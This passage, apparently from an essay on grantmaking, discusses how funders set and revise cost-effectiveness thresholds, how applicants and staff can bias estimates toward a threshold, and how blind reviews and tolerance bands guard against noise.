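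Funders without a numerical scale have a harder time comparing projects across years. Open Philanthropy's tiers rank grants relative to each other, so staff can't compare a project that missed tier 4 in 2022 with one from 2026 unless they put both on the same list. Re-ranking a few dozen reference grants every year along with the new ones would link the lists.

### Estimates that fit the threshold

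Grant applicants can fit their budgets to any published threshold, as drug companies can with their prices. According to OHE (2020), health systems increasingly pay for a medicine only at a price that keeps its cost per unit of health within the threshold. If a project does 80 units of good and the threshold is 8 units per $1m, the applicant can ask for up to $10m. If the threshold loosens to 4 units, the applicant can ask for up to $20m for the same work. A funder that loosens its threshold therefore needs to check budgets more carefully, or it will pay more for projects it would have funded anyway.

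Staff can also adjust the estimate, often without meaning to. A cost-effectiveness model might multiply five uncertain inputs, such as the chance of success and the number of people the project reaches. If a sympathetic grantmaker sets each input 5% too high, each choice looks reasonable by itself, but the final estimate is about 1.28 times what it should be (1.05⁵). A project that should score 8 then scores 10.2 and passes a threshold of 10.

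The temptation to revise a project's estimate is greatest just after the threshold rises. A project that scored 9 passes when the threshold is 8 but fails when it rises to 10, so its supporters look for benefits that the model left out, and nobody looks as hard for missing costs. Some of the benefits they find may be real, which makes the bias hard to prove.

GiveWell (2026) describes its cost-effectiveness numbers as "extremely rough". It says it focuses on whether a programme is above the threshold, not on how far above, and relies heavily on other factors, such as an organisation's track record, when two estimates are close. This is a sensible way to use rough numbers, but it means the most important judgement is often whether a programme is above the threshold, which is also where a small bias matters most.

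A funder can reduce the problem by having staff finish their estimates before they learn the new threshold. NICE had a similar safeguard during its transition, because its committees had set their limits for the paused medicines under the old range. A funder can also give a random sample of projects to a second team that doesn't know the first team's scores. GiveWell and Coefficient Giving learned how far apart their estimates were only by evaluating each other's grants, though the gap doesn't prove that either side had adjusted its figures.

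A cluster of scores just above the threshold is a weaker sign. If 20 projects score between 10 and 11 and only four between 9 and 10, staff may have scored generously, or may have stopped working on projects that were about to fail.

A funder can also mistake honest errors in its estimates for real changes. Suppose the right threshold stays at 10 for six years, but the funder's estimates of it are 10, 12, 9, 11, 8 and 10. Yearly updating changes the threshold five times and leaves it off by 1 on average. The 25% rule keeps it at 10 throughout, which is correct every year. The band therefore protects grantees completely in this example, although it could not shield them from the real changes in the earlier one.

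The width of the band has to suit the size of the errors in the funder's estimates. If an estimate has a standard error of 15%, it will be more than 25% off by chance about one year in ten. Over five yearly reviews, the risk of at least one false alarm is about 40%, assuming the errors are independent and normally distributed. With a standard error of 10%, the yearly risk is only about 1%. A funder with poor estimates could use a wider band, but it would then react late to real changes. It may do better to keep the band and get a second, independent estimate whenever the first falls outside it. With a standard error of 15%, both estimates would be more than 25% off in only about one review in a hundred.

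A funder can act quickly on news about budgets, because it knows its own almost exactly and can find out within days that another large donor has gone bankrupt. Estimates of how much good a project does are far less certain, so a funder should want more evidence before changing the threshold in response to them.
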